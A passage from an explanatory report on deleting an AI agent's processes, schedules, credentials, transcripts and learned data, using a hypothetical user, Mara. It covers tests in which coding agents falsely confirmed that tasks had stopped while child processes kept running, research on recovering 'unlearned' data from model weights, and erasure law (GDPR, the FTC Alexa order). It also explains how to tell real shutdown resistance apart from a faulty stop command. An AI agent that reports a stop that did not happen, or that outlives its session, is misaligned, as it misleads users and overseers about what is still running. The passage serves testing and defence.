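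These stop tests used a script instead of a language model to issue commands, so the surviving process was the fault of Claude Code's own program. Even a model that followed every instruction would have received the same false confirmation and passed it on to the user.

Five identical results out of five is a small sample, compatible with a true rate as low as 57% by the paper's calculation. But the script made every run nearly the same, so chance is less of a concern than whether the result applies more widely. The tests covered one version of each product, running without its interactive screen, so they didn't include any stop button that a person at the keyboard would have had.

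The researchers judged every result by checking the container because the agents' messages were unreliable. In one experiment, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent program had refused to run.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Li and colleagues notified the vendors. Anthropic (2026) lists a related change in its Claude Code changelog on 14 October. When a user exits Claude Code, the program now signals background commands to stop and kills any still running 1.5 seconds later. Previously, some could keep running after the user exited from full-screen mode.

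This change applies to exiting Claude Code, whereas the failed test used TaskStop, which ends one task while the session continues. An entry of 9 November changes TaskStop, but only by shortening the text it returns for long commands. Anyone who relies on TaskStop can test it in their own version by stopping a harmless command like `sleep 300` and checking whether the process is still running.

Later repairs show how many separate routes a stop can take. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notes, first recorded version 2.1.335 on 3 December. It fixed these faults:

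- In the VS Code editor on Windows, most background tasks, such as test web servers, kept running after the user closed their chat.
- The command `claude stop` sometimes did nothing, and printed nothing, just after the background service had died.
- A reply that had stopped to ask for permission could run again after a cloud session restarted.

*Compare Versions*, another copy of the notes, lists a fix for a Stop button that didn't stop a background subagent (a helper agent that works on part of a task). This fault is potentially more serious than an orphaned script like Mara's, which can only follow its code, because a subagent can keep calling the model and choosing new actions.

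Users have reported similar problems in several products. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, an agent's test runs continued at high processor load after the user closed the editor. *Reload Window does not terminate extension child processes (Claude Code hangs)* describes up to three orphaned Claude processes that used a total of about 3.3 gigabytes of memory. The new session couldn't connect properly and hung, so the user had to kill the old processes by hand.

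These are individual reports, so they can't show how common the faults are, but they do show the damage the faults can do. The user who tested `sleep 300` pointed out that two builds could run at once in the same project and overwrite each other's files.

### Work that has no process to stop

A search of the process table finds only what is running at that moment. If Mara's agent added a line to the server's scheduler to run the portal check at seven each morning, a search at noon would not find it. The scheduler would start the script again the next day, even if she had removed the agent. If the agent had installed the script as a system service, the service manager might restart it seconds after she killed it.

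Coding agents also have their own schedulers. When Li and colleagues resumed a Claude Code session without the interactive screen, a previously scheduled task was still there. It didn't fire during the 200 seconds they waited. This is weak evidence that it would never fire, because they didn't test a longer wait or a session with the interactive screen.

Anthropic often designs Claude Code to keep scheduled work running. Its `/loop` command repeats a prompt at intervals. Since 5 October 2026, a background session waiting for its next repeat stays open through software updates and memory shortages, because a restart could silently lose the repeat. Since 8 October, pressing Ctrl+C twice at the idle prompt of a background session closes the user's view of it but leaves the loop running. The user has to press Esc to stop the loop.

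A process that keeps running after its coding agent stops is useful to someone who starts a long job and goes home, but unwelcome to someone who believes Ctrl+C will end it. The program behaves the same way in both cases, so whether this counts as a fault depends on what the user was told.

In a cloud session, a loop's timer ends when the container does. Since 6 November, Claude Code has displayed a notice of this when it confirms the loop, and has offered a kind of loop that continues after the container ends. If Mara accepted that offer, destroying the container would not be enough to stop the loop.

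Scheduled cloud tasks can also have connectors, which give them access to the user's accounts on outside services such as email. On 3 November Anthropic added a warning for new tasks that receive connectors the user didn't request. An old task with a mail connector could keep reading Mara's messages long after she closed the chat where she created it.

Deleting the environment where a task runs may not delete the task. Anthropic lets customers run Claude's cloud sessions on their own machines, in what it calls a self-hosted environment. Until 14 October, deleting such an environment left its scheduled routines switched on, and their runs failed. Deletion now turns the routines off.

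Other results of an agent's work are separate from the agent from the start. A virtual machine it rented keeps running, and costing money, until somebody deletes it. Code it published to a website keeps responding to visitors' requests. An email it sent is already in someone else's mailbox. Some agents can reverse part of their work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that logs the changes it makes to files so that it can undo them, though such a log can't be used to take back an email.

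### Transcripts and fetched pages

An agent's records also stay on the disk after it is stopped. Li and colleagues had an agent write a note and then delete the file that held it. The text survived in the session transcript, which had recorded the agent writing it. If the user resumes the session, the model can read the note again, and the note could affect the agent's choices as the revoked preferences did in running sessions.

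The researchers also had each agent fetch a web page through the shell, then searched the container after the task ended. The page's content was in the transcript in all 15 runs, five with each agent. If Mara's coding agent had opened her appointment page while testing the script, the page could remain in the transcript after the script and its log were gone.

An earlier attempt at this test passed by mistake. Two of the agents had used a fetching tool that refused to contact the test server, so no page arrived and the search found no leftover content. Li and colleagues noticed the mistake and changed the test. Anyone who checks for leftover content needs to confirm first that the agent received the content.

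By default, Claude Code clears transcripts after 30 days and old task lists on the same timer, according to *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026), a design manual for teams of Claude Code agents. Since 14 October, transcripts have also recorded the standing instructions, tools and settings sent with each request, so that a transcript the user chooses to share can reproduce the request exactly.

Users who don't want to wait can run `claude purge`. The command's wording changed on 26 October to make clear that it deletes data only on the user's computer, not data Anthropic stores.

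### Credentials that still work

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its logins, because the service that issued a login determines whether it is valid. Services often give software an access token, a string of characters it presents instead of a password, which may last minutes or hours. Many also issue a refresh token, which can last months and lets the program get a new access token whenever the old one expires.

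The difference between access tokens and refresh tokens matters when someone tries to cut off access. If Mara's agent holds both and she only waits for the access token to expire, any program with the refresh token can get a new access token. Revoking only the refresh token may leave an already issued access token working until it expires, because some services check a token's signature and expiry date but not whether it has been revoked.

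An orphaned process can do less damage if its credentials expire quickly than if it holds a password or key with no expiry date. The notes for Claude Code 2.1.335 mention tool servers whose access tokens last five minutes. An orphaned process with only one of these tokens would lose access within five minutes, even if everybody had forgotten about it. In the same version, Anthropic also limited how long a user's permission for Claude to control other apps on a Mac lasts. This approval now ends after two hours without use, or 24 hours after it was given.

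Deleting a login from the agent's settings doesn't remove it from a process that has already read it. Process 611 loaded the portal password when it started and still has a copy in memory, so Mara has to change the password at the clinic. Even then, the script may stay logged in until the clinic ends the session.

Letting a login expire may also fail to stop an agent if the program has another one. Claude Code can hold separate sign-ins for Anthropic's subscription and its developer service. When the subscription sign-in expires, the program may continue on the developer one and charge the organisation behind it. A company that relied on the expiry date to shut out a former contractor's agent could find it still working on a different account. Anthropic made the subscription sign-in's expiry date visible through `claude auth status` on 4 November and added a warning about the possible switch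 two days later.

An agent's access is easier to end cleanly if the agent has its own login. If Mara gave the agent her password, she can't cancel its access without changing that password, and the clinic can't tell the agent's visits from hers in its records. If the clinic offers separate logins for software, she can revoke the agent's and keep hers. If a forgotten job then tried to log in at seven the next morning, the clinic's records would show a refused login under the agent's name.

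Revoking the agent's access early in the cleanup blocks even the processes that nobody has found. But if the agent used its own credentials to rent a machine, revoking them may leave nobody with permission to delete it. The owner should therefore keep a separate administrator login for the cleanup.

### Why a confirmed stop needs checking

The message "task stopped" is based on the agent program's own list, which may not match what the operating system is actually running. The mismatch can go in either direction. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity found the reverse of the Claude Code fault. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes finished commands that the tool still displayed as running. Helper processes kept using the processor, and the Stop button didn't clear them.

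In Claude Code's agent teams, closing the main session also ends the other agents. Wang notes that if the user later resumes the session, the lead agent may send messages to teammates that no longer exist.

A check therefore has to use a source other than the program that reported the stop: the operating system's process table for a process, the scheduler's own list for a scheduled job, and the issuing service for a login.

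A false confirmation is worse than an error message because the user stops checking. While Mara believes the script is running, she may look at its log or notice a warning from the clinic. Once the agent tells her it has stopped the script, she has no reason to look, but the script keeps its access. If the clinic locks her account after too many logins, she may not connect the lockout with a program she thinks ended last week.

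Nothing in these cases suggests that a model was trying to avoid shutdown. The stop tests used a script in place of the model, and `sleep 300` only waits for 300 seconds. The processes that kept running were children of a process that someone had ended without ending the rest of the group. This is a long-standing fault that also affects software that doesn't use AI.

A process that is still running after a shutdown command is poor evidence that an agent resisted shutdown, because a badly written stop command produces the same result. To show resistance, an investigator would need a record of the model choosing to keep the process running, such as by moving it out of its process group after learning of the shutdown. They would also need to repeat the test with a script in place of the model. If the script's process also survives, the stop command is at fault.

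## Personal data in model weights and the limits of unlearning

Stopping an agent and erasing its files does not change a model that a company has already trained on the agent's conversations. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. No single weight holds Mara's sentence about the clinic, so nobody can delete it like a row in a database. Machine unlearning methods are designed to remove the influence of chosen training data from the weights.

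### When an agent's conversations enter training

The agent on Mara's server calls a hosted model through an API. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train on API or business data unless the customer opts in. Consumer products have different rules. The table draws on the OpenAI page, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

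| | ChatGPT and Codex | Claude consumer plans | Gemini apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| When chats may be used for training | Unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Chats left out | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| How long the company may keep the data | No separate period given for training data | Up to 5 years in training pipelines, without identifying details | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |
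| Feedback from users who have turned training off | May bring the whole conversation into training | Kept for 5 years | May be used for training, with the last 24 hours of chats |

Agents can add more than chat messages to training data. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on full Codex environments, and opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser, among the data that can be used for training. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless that content is copied into the conversation. Google counts chats imported from other assistants as Gemini activity. If Mara moved her history to Gemini and left Keep Activity on, her old conversations could become training data for a second company.

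Anthropic won't use a deleted chat to train later models, but the chat stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. Turning off the training setting doesn't remove chats from those runs or models either. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, even with the setting off, the company may use chats that its safety software has flagged to improve its internal safety models.

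OpenAI applies its opt-out to new conversations and doesn't explain what happens to models it has already trained. At Google, deleting activity doesn't delete chats that human reviewers have seen, because Google has already disconnected those chats from the user's account. But removing Mara's name from a chat may not hide who she is if the chat also mentions her clinic, her city and the pharmacy where her cousin works.

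A model trained on a chat won't necessarily reproduce it. Models don't retain most individual sentences from their training data, although they sometimes reproduce text that appeared there only a few times.

### Exact unlearning with shards

The surest way to remove Mara's data is to train the model again without it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this as their standard in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the deleted data would. Different data can also lead to the same weights, so confirming that unlearning was exact requires examining how the company made the model, not just the finished weights.

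Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the work:

1. The company splits its data into shards, with each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete a record, it returns to the weights saved before that record's slice and retrains only that model from there.

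Suppose a company splits a million records into 20 shards, each with 50 slices of 1,000 records. Mara's record is in slice 31 of shard 7, so the models trained on the other 19 shards are unaffected. To remove her record, the company restores the shard 7 model's weights from just before slice 31 and trains on slices 31 to 50 without it. Retraining on the whole shard would take a twentieth of the original work, while repeating these 20 slices takes about a fiftieth, if every slice takes equally long.

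The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If *K* requests arrive together and fall on the 20 shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − (19/20)^*K*). The table compares the speed-up this implies with the results Bourtoule and colleagues obtained using 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Requests | Expected shards to retrain | Speed-up from shards alone | Reported speed-up with slices |
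|---|---|---|---|
| 8, shopping records | 6.7 | 3.0 times | 4.63 times |
| 18, photographs of house numbers | 12.1 | 1.7 times | 2.45 times |
| 39, ImageNet photographs | 17.3 | 1.2 times | 1.36 times |
| 60 | 19.1 | 1.05 times | Not reported |

This agrees with the finding that sharding helps only while there are fewer than three unlearning requests per shard. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the two simpler tasks but by 19 points on ImageNet. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything the starting model had learned.

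SISA is a poor fit for large language models. Their abilities depend on training one model on an enormous amount of text, and each SISA model would see only a twentieth of it. To write text, the company would have to run 20 models for every token and combine their predictions, whereas a majority vote works for labelling photographs. Saving the weights before every slice would produce 1,000 checkpoints, which would take up 16 terabytes for models with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each.

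Mara may also have mentioned the clinic in a dozen chats. The company could put all her chats in one shard, but her sister's chats about her might be in another.

### Approximate unlearning, TOFU and MUSE

Most research on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which trains the finished model a little more so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and makes the deleted text less likely. Taken too far, it damages the model's other abilities. Gradient difference (GD) adds ordinary training on data the model should keep. If *L* is the model's prediction error, GD minimises

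−*L*(data to forget) + *L*(data to keep).

A variant called KL minimisation replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the deleted text less likely than it was under the original model, and makes smaller updates as the text's probability falls.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, January 2024) introduced a test with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. None of the methods tested in the original paper worked well.

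Later that year, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting 1% of the authors. The score is a p-value from a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw those authors, so 0.99 means the test detected no difference. That result is easier to get with only two authors and 40 questions.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, using the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. The tests checked whether a model could still repeat the text or answer questions about it, and whether it still revealed that it had been trained on the text. They also measured damage to other knowledge and how well the methods handled large deletions and successive requests. Most methods reduced repetition and recall, but only one avoided severe leaks about what had been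 in the training data. NPO was among the most effective at removing knowledge, but it sharply reduced the model's usefulness.

The leak about training data can occur even if the model never repeats a word. A model usually predicts text from its training data unusually well. If unlearning makes it predict Mara's messages unusually badly instead, that also reveals that they were once there. Lee and colleagues measure this with a test that tries to distinguish forgotten text from text the model never saw. If *A* is the test's accuracy score on the unlearned model and *B* is its score on a model retrained without the text, the leak is

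(*A* − *B*) / *B*.

A result near zero is good, and a large positive or negative one is bad. If the test scores 0.5 (no better than guessing) on the retrained model and 0.8 on the unlearned one, the leak is 0.6.

### How unlearned information comes back

A model can pass such tests and recover the information later. Companies often compress models by rounding their weights so that they run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.39, both values can round to 0.4.

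Further training can also undo unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, simulated an attacker by training a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then testing it on others that couldn't be guessed from them. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy on those other facts. The training hadn't supplied them, so they must still have been in the weights. The results also suggest that facts learned in a late round of training are easier to remove, so tests that use such facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

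Careful probing can sometimes recover facts deleted from a model. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried to recover facts that an editing method had removed from the model GPT-J. Their attacks, some of which read the model's intermediate layers, succeeded 38% of the time.

Most of these attacks require access to the weights, so they are more dangerous for models that anyone can download. With a closed model, Mara's main risk would be that the provider itself brings the information back by compressing the model or training it further.

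One defence is to train a new model from the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes adding noise to the unlearned model's weights, then training the noisy model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Because the new model learns from those outputs, it is less likely to inherit knowledge that the old one had only suppressed. On small language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% of the compute. The method makes unlearning more durable, but it takes far too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. The experiments also removed skills rather than facts about one person.

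### Information that passes between weights and memory

An agent with stored memory has another way to recover what its model has unlearned. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. If a company removes Mara's clinic from the weights but leaves it in memory, a search can put it back in the agent's context, and later training can return it to the weights. If the company clears only the memory, the model may produce the fact from its weights and the agent may save it again.

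Their procedure starts with memory, so that the deleted fact isn't in the context during later training. It blocks the deleted memory from searches and follows recorded links to everything derived from it. Then it trains the model to answer questions about the deleted material as an untrained model with random weights would, while continuing ordinary training on the rest.

The procedure keeps derived items that still have another source, so a summary of Mara's messages about the clinic and about lunch could remain, whereas Linera would erase it. This conflicts with the paper's formal definition, which requires removing everything derived from the deleted memory.

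Wang and colleagues tested a medical model with 8 billion parameters on exam questions, not patients' records. In the main test, they tried to make it forget 100 questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the questions it should forget | 89% | 73% |
| Correct answers to similar questions it had never seen | 91% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of the stored memory on the questions it should forget | 78% | 14% |
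| Accuracy of the stored memory on other questions | 54% | 56% |

The fall to 73% on the forgotten questions is hard to interpret. The model scored 92.5% on unseen questions, so if the two sets were equally difficult, a model that had never seen the forgotten questions would have scored about the same on them. By the standard in *MUSE*, a much lower score could itself reveal what the model had been made to forget. However, the score on the study's own test for traces of training data fell from 0.64 to 0.55, which is closer to guessing.

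Training the weights accounted for most of the change in answers. The model scored 74% with that step alone and 86% with the memory step alone. The paper demonstrates backflow, in which one store refills the other, in only one case study, so its main results show that both stores can be cleaned but not how often backflow happens.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested the combination more broadly. They used GD, KL and NPO to make two models forget ten of TOFU's authors, then added mem0 and a search tool. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the wording of the answers matches that of the correct answers. The first figure in each pair is for the forgotten authors, and the second is for the authors the model should remember.

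| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – |
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
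| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Memory raised the score for forgotten authors in five of the six unlearned models, and Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the weights. But according to a caption in their paper, neither the memory nor the search pages contained the forgotten authors, while another passage describes search data covering all 200 authors and a memory built from the same profiles.

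The scores fit the caption better. Memory added an average of about 22 points for the authors the models should remember, but only 1 point for forgotten authors with Llama and 7 with Qwen. If the memory had contained both groups, the gains should have been more similar. Seeing other authors' profiles may have helped the models phrase their guesses about the forgotten authors more like the correct answers. The results don't include a model trained without the ten authors, so they don't show how high a model could score by guessing.

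The experiment is stronger evidence that a test of the weights doesn't predict how the whole agent will behave. With Qwen, KL had the lowest score for forgotten authors when the model used only its weights, but the highest when it could also use memory and search.

Low scores didn't always mean successful forgetting either. When Qwen had only the search tool, 24% to 58% of its answers were empty, depending on the method and the group of authors. A company that counted those blanks as deletions would be mistaking a malfunction for the removal of personal data.

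### Keeping facts in a database instead

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. A limited memory language model learns grammar and reasoning in training but looks up facts in a database, so that deleting a fact shouldn't require unlearning. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether this works by asking the same questions under three conditions:

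- The fact is in the database and the model can search it.
- The fact is gone but the model can still search. A correct answer could come from the weights or from another entry.
- The fact is gone and the search is off. A correct answer can come only from the weights.

The model answered correctly from its weights in about 13 of 12,228 deletions (0.11%). When search was on, the rate depended on what else was in the database.

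| Database | Correct answers after deletion, with search on |
|---|---|
| The model's own database, 54.6 million facts | 0.7% |
| Test database with one plain entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Entries stored under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Entries with similar questions but different answers | 7.2% |
| Extra entries that lead to the same answer | 13.6% |

In one example, the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States. The model then retrieved an entry naming the same city as the seat of the US government. In Mara's case, an entry recording that she sees a heart specialist could replace the deleted one about the clinic.

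The 13.6% figure understates the problem, because the model answered only about a third of the questions in that group correctly before the deletion, and its score afterwards was about two-fifths of that. The system's settings also made this kind of error more likely, because they had it use the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the question.

This design moves the problem from the weights to the database, where an operator can at least find and remove entries. Raeesi and Roed tested only one model, with 382 million parameters. A larger model has more room to memorise facts, so its weights might leak more.

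### Deleting the model or filtering its answers

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, to delete models rather than try to remove the influence of users' data from them. According to the FTC, Everalbum had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them, and had used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition. Under the settlement, the company had to delete the retained photos, face data it had derived without users' express consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

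Deleting every copy of a model ensures that no personal data remains in its weights. But it also destroys everything the model learned from data the company was entitled to use. That loss is easier to justify when a company built the model on data it had no right to use than when one of millions of users withdraws her consent.

In Europe, a company's duties depend partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or by querying it. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider all the means that somebody is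 reasonably likely to use. In some cases, they may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully.

Companies that rely on filtering outputs argue that a model holds no records to erase. Anthropic explains on its page about privacy requests that models don't store text as a database does or consult their training data after training, which limits the company's ability to find one person's information. It uses techniques that make Claude less likely to reproduce training data, and it invites people to report answers that contain their personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority made a similar argument in a 2024 discussion paper, saying that language models don't store personal data and that people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs.

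A company can also add a filter the same day without damaging the model's other abilities, and can correct it if it blocks too much.

A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads or steals the model can run it without the filter. Even with the filter in place, a rephrased question may get past it. The Board's test covers extraction from the model itself, and a filter on the chat window can't satisfy that part, but the opinion accepts output filters as a way to reduce risk. A filter also has to recognise what it should block, so, as with a deletion list for backups, the company might have to record Mara's heart complaint to hide it.

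For a closed model, a good filter may be enough to keep strangers from learning about Mara's clinic through the chat window. But the provider still has weights that may contain the information, so filtering isn't erasure. Approximate unlearning at least changes the weights, but the compression and retraining experiments show that a company can't assume the information is gone because the model has stopped repeating it.

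## How regulators have enforced erasure, from Alexa to the 2025 European review

A company that deletes Mara's chat but keeps a summary of it may be breaking the law. In Europe, that depends mainly on Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Suppose a company in the EU runs Mara's agent, and she asks it to erase everything about the clinic.

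### When a company has to erase

Under Article 17, the company must erase personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies:

- It no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal ground for using the data.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue. No reason can override an objection to direct marketing.
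- The company used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- The company collected the data when offering an online service to a child, relying on consent.

Mara has a strong claim under the second ground because her message is about her health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten conditions applies. The likely one here is her explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time. If she had asked the agent to forget a favourite restaurant, the company might argue that it still needed the fact to fulfil their contract. That argument wouldn't work for the fact about the clinic, because the only contracts that count under Article 9 are those with health professionals.

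The company can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. Each exception covers only the data needed, so if tax law requires the company to keep Mara's invoices, it may keep those but not the transcript. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so a US court's order to keep deleted chats, like the one against OpenAI, wouldn't qualify. The company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead.

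### The reply, the recipients and the proof

Article 12 of the GDPR gives the company one month to tell Mara what it has done. If she writes on 3 March, it has until 3 April. If the request is complex or the company has many requests, it can take until 3 June, but it must tell her so and explain why by 3 April. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. These deadlines apply only to the reply, and the erasure itself must happen without undue delay, which may be sooner.

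Article 12 doesn't prescribe a form for the request. If Mara types "forget about my clinic" into the chat window and the agent replies that it has done so, the company would find it hard to argue that it never received a request. But memory systems often fail to act on such messages, so the one-month deadline could pass without anyone at the company learning of her request.

Under Article 19, the company must also tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Mara asks who the recipients were, the company has to tell her. The recipients might include the model's host, an outside memory service and a booking website. An agent may choose its own tools as it works, so the company needs a record of where the agent sent her data. Article 19 doesn't itself require recipients to erase anything, so Mara may have to write to some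 of them herself.

Article 5(2) requires the company to show that it follows the GDPR's principles, one of which is to keep identifiable data no longer than necessary. The agent's reply that it has forgotten the clinic would be poor evidence. A log of deletions from each store would be better, as long as it didn't contain the deleted data.

### Which leftovers the duty covers

Article 17 applies to "personal data concerning" the person who asks for erasure, no matter who wrote the data. It doesn't mention embeddings, caches or summaries, so the table's entries on what Mara's agent stores are based on the article's general wording.

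| Item | Does the duty cover it? | What the company could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Message, transcript, saved portal pages | Clearly | Only whether an exception applies |
| Summary or extracted fact about Mara | Clearly | Whether it needs a vague fact, such as "keeps Tuesdays free", for its service |
| Embedding stored next to its text | Clearly | Little, since the text shows whom it concerns |
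| Embedding whose text is gone | Disputed | Whether anyone could still link the numbers to her |
| Security log | Clearly, if it identifies her | Whether it needs part of the log for a legal duty or claim |
| Backup | Clearly | How long it may wait, on which regulators disagree |
| KV cache | Probably | Little in practice, since most entries expire within a day |
| Model weights | Disputed | Whether anyone could extract her data from that particular model |
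| Scheduled portal check | Clearly | Little, if she has withdrawn her consent |

The scheduled check also collects new health data every morning, and the company has no obvious right to do so without Mara's consent. The company therefore has to stop the check as well as erase what it has saved.

### The transcripts Alexa kept

The United States has no general federal law like Article 17. The FTC has instead enforced deletion through consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and through the children's privacy law COPPA. It used both against Amazon over Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers.

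Alexa made an audio recording and a written transcript of each request, and Amazon kept both indefinitely by default. Amazon told users that they could delete their voice recordings at any time. The United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief*, filed on 31 May 2023, alleges that until mid-2019 Amazon deleted only the audio. When a user pressed "delete recording", the transcript disappeared from the screen but stayed in other data stores, and Amazon kept using it to improve its products.

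Amazon had the same kind of trouble with location data from the Alexa app. Some of it sat in secondary stores that users' deletion requests didn't reach. The complaint gives this history:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Amazon discovered the problem |
| October 2018 | It wrongly recorded the problem as fixed |
| April 2019 | It found that the problem remained |
| September 2019 | It took corrective action, but found more deletion errors |
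| August 2020 to early 2022 | It found further errors on four occasions |

Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to their requests, let parents review the recordings, and improve speech recognition. According to the complaint, responding to a request takes a few seconds, and neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever.

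Amazon settled. The US Department of Justice announced the court's order in July 2023, with a civil penalty of $25 million. The complaint put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the penalty was worth less than 35 minutes of it. The required changes probably matter more. Under the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon must:

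- delete recordings, their full transcripts and the app's location data when users ask;
- delete children's personal information when parents ask;
- find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent wants to keep them or the child returns;
- stop misrepresenting what it keeps, deletes or lets employees see;
- stop using deleted data to create or improve models and other products;
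- run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years.

Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the order. HIPAA Journal reported that the company disagreed with the FTC's claims and said its privacy protections were strong.

### How far the Alexa case covers derived memories

An Alexa transcript was a derived record, much like a memory that mem0 writes. Software produced the transcript from something the user said, and after the user deleted the recording, the transcript stayed where the user could no longer see it. The situation is very similar if Mara deletes a chat and her agent keeps "Attends cardiology clinic on Tuesdays".

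The order itself is less helpful on summaries. It requires Amazon to delete "full-text transcripts", which don't include a one-line memory. The memory could instead count as a "data product", which the order defines to include derived data and anything produced by inference. The order lets Amazon keep using data products it made before a deletion. If Alexa had written the memory in June and Mara had deleted her recording in July, Amazon could apparently keep the memory but not use the deleted recording to write another. The same clause lets Amazon keep using models it had already trained, whereas Everalbum had to delete its facial recognition models.

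The charge of deception also depended on what Amazon had told its users. OpenAI warns in its help pages that deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, so the same charge would be harder to bring against OpenAI. The complaint's other main argument, unfairness, is more useful to Mara. It rests partly on users having no way to find out whether Amazon had carried out their requests, and most users of AI agents have no way to find out either.

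The order is a settlement, so it binds only Amazon, and no court ruled on the disputed points. The order is good evidence that the FTC regards a hidden word-for-word copy as a failure to delete. The GDPR gives Mara a stronger claim over summaries, because that claim doesn't depend on what the company promised or when the software wrote the text.

### What 764 organisations told European regulators

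The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose the right to erasure for its 2025 joint review because people often exercise it and often complain about it. That year, 32 data protection authorities asked organisations how they handle erasure requests. The Board adopted its report on 10 February 2026 and published it on 18 February. The report covers 764 replies, of which 431 came from the public sector, 325 from the private sector and eight from others. The questions were about erasure in general rather than AI agents, but several of the seven recurring problems the report identifies would affect Mara's request.

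| Problem | What the authorities found | What could happen to Mara's request |
|---|---|---|
| No proper procedure | 17 authorities reported this; some organisations couldn't find all the data, and one thought emails didn't count | Staff clear the chat database but miss the memory index |
| Poor training | Some staff may not recognise an erasure request | Nobody passes on a request typed into the chat |
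| Too little information | 13 authorities reported this | She never learns that the agent keeps memories separately |
| Misused exceptions | More than a dozen authorities reported difficulties; some organisations refused without examining the individual case | The company cites "legal reasons" for keeping everything |
| Unclear retention periods | One organisation applied its longest period to all its data | Her chat stays as long as her invoices |
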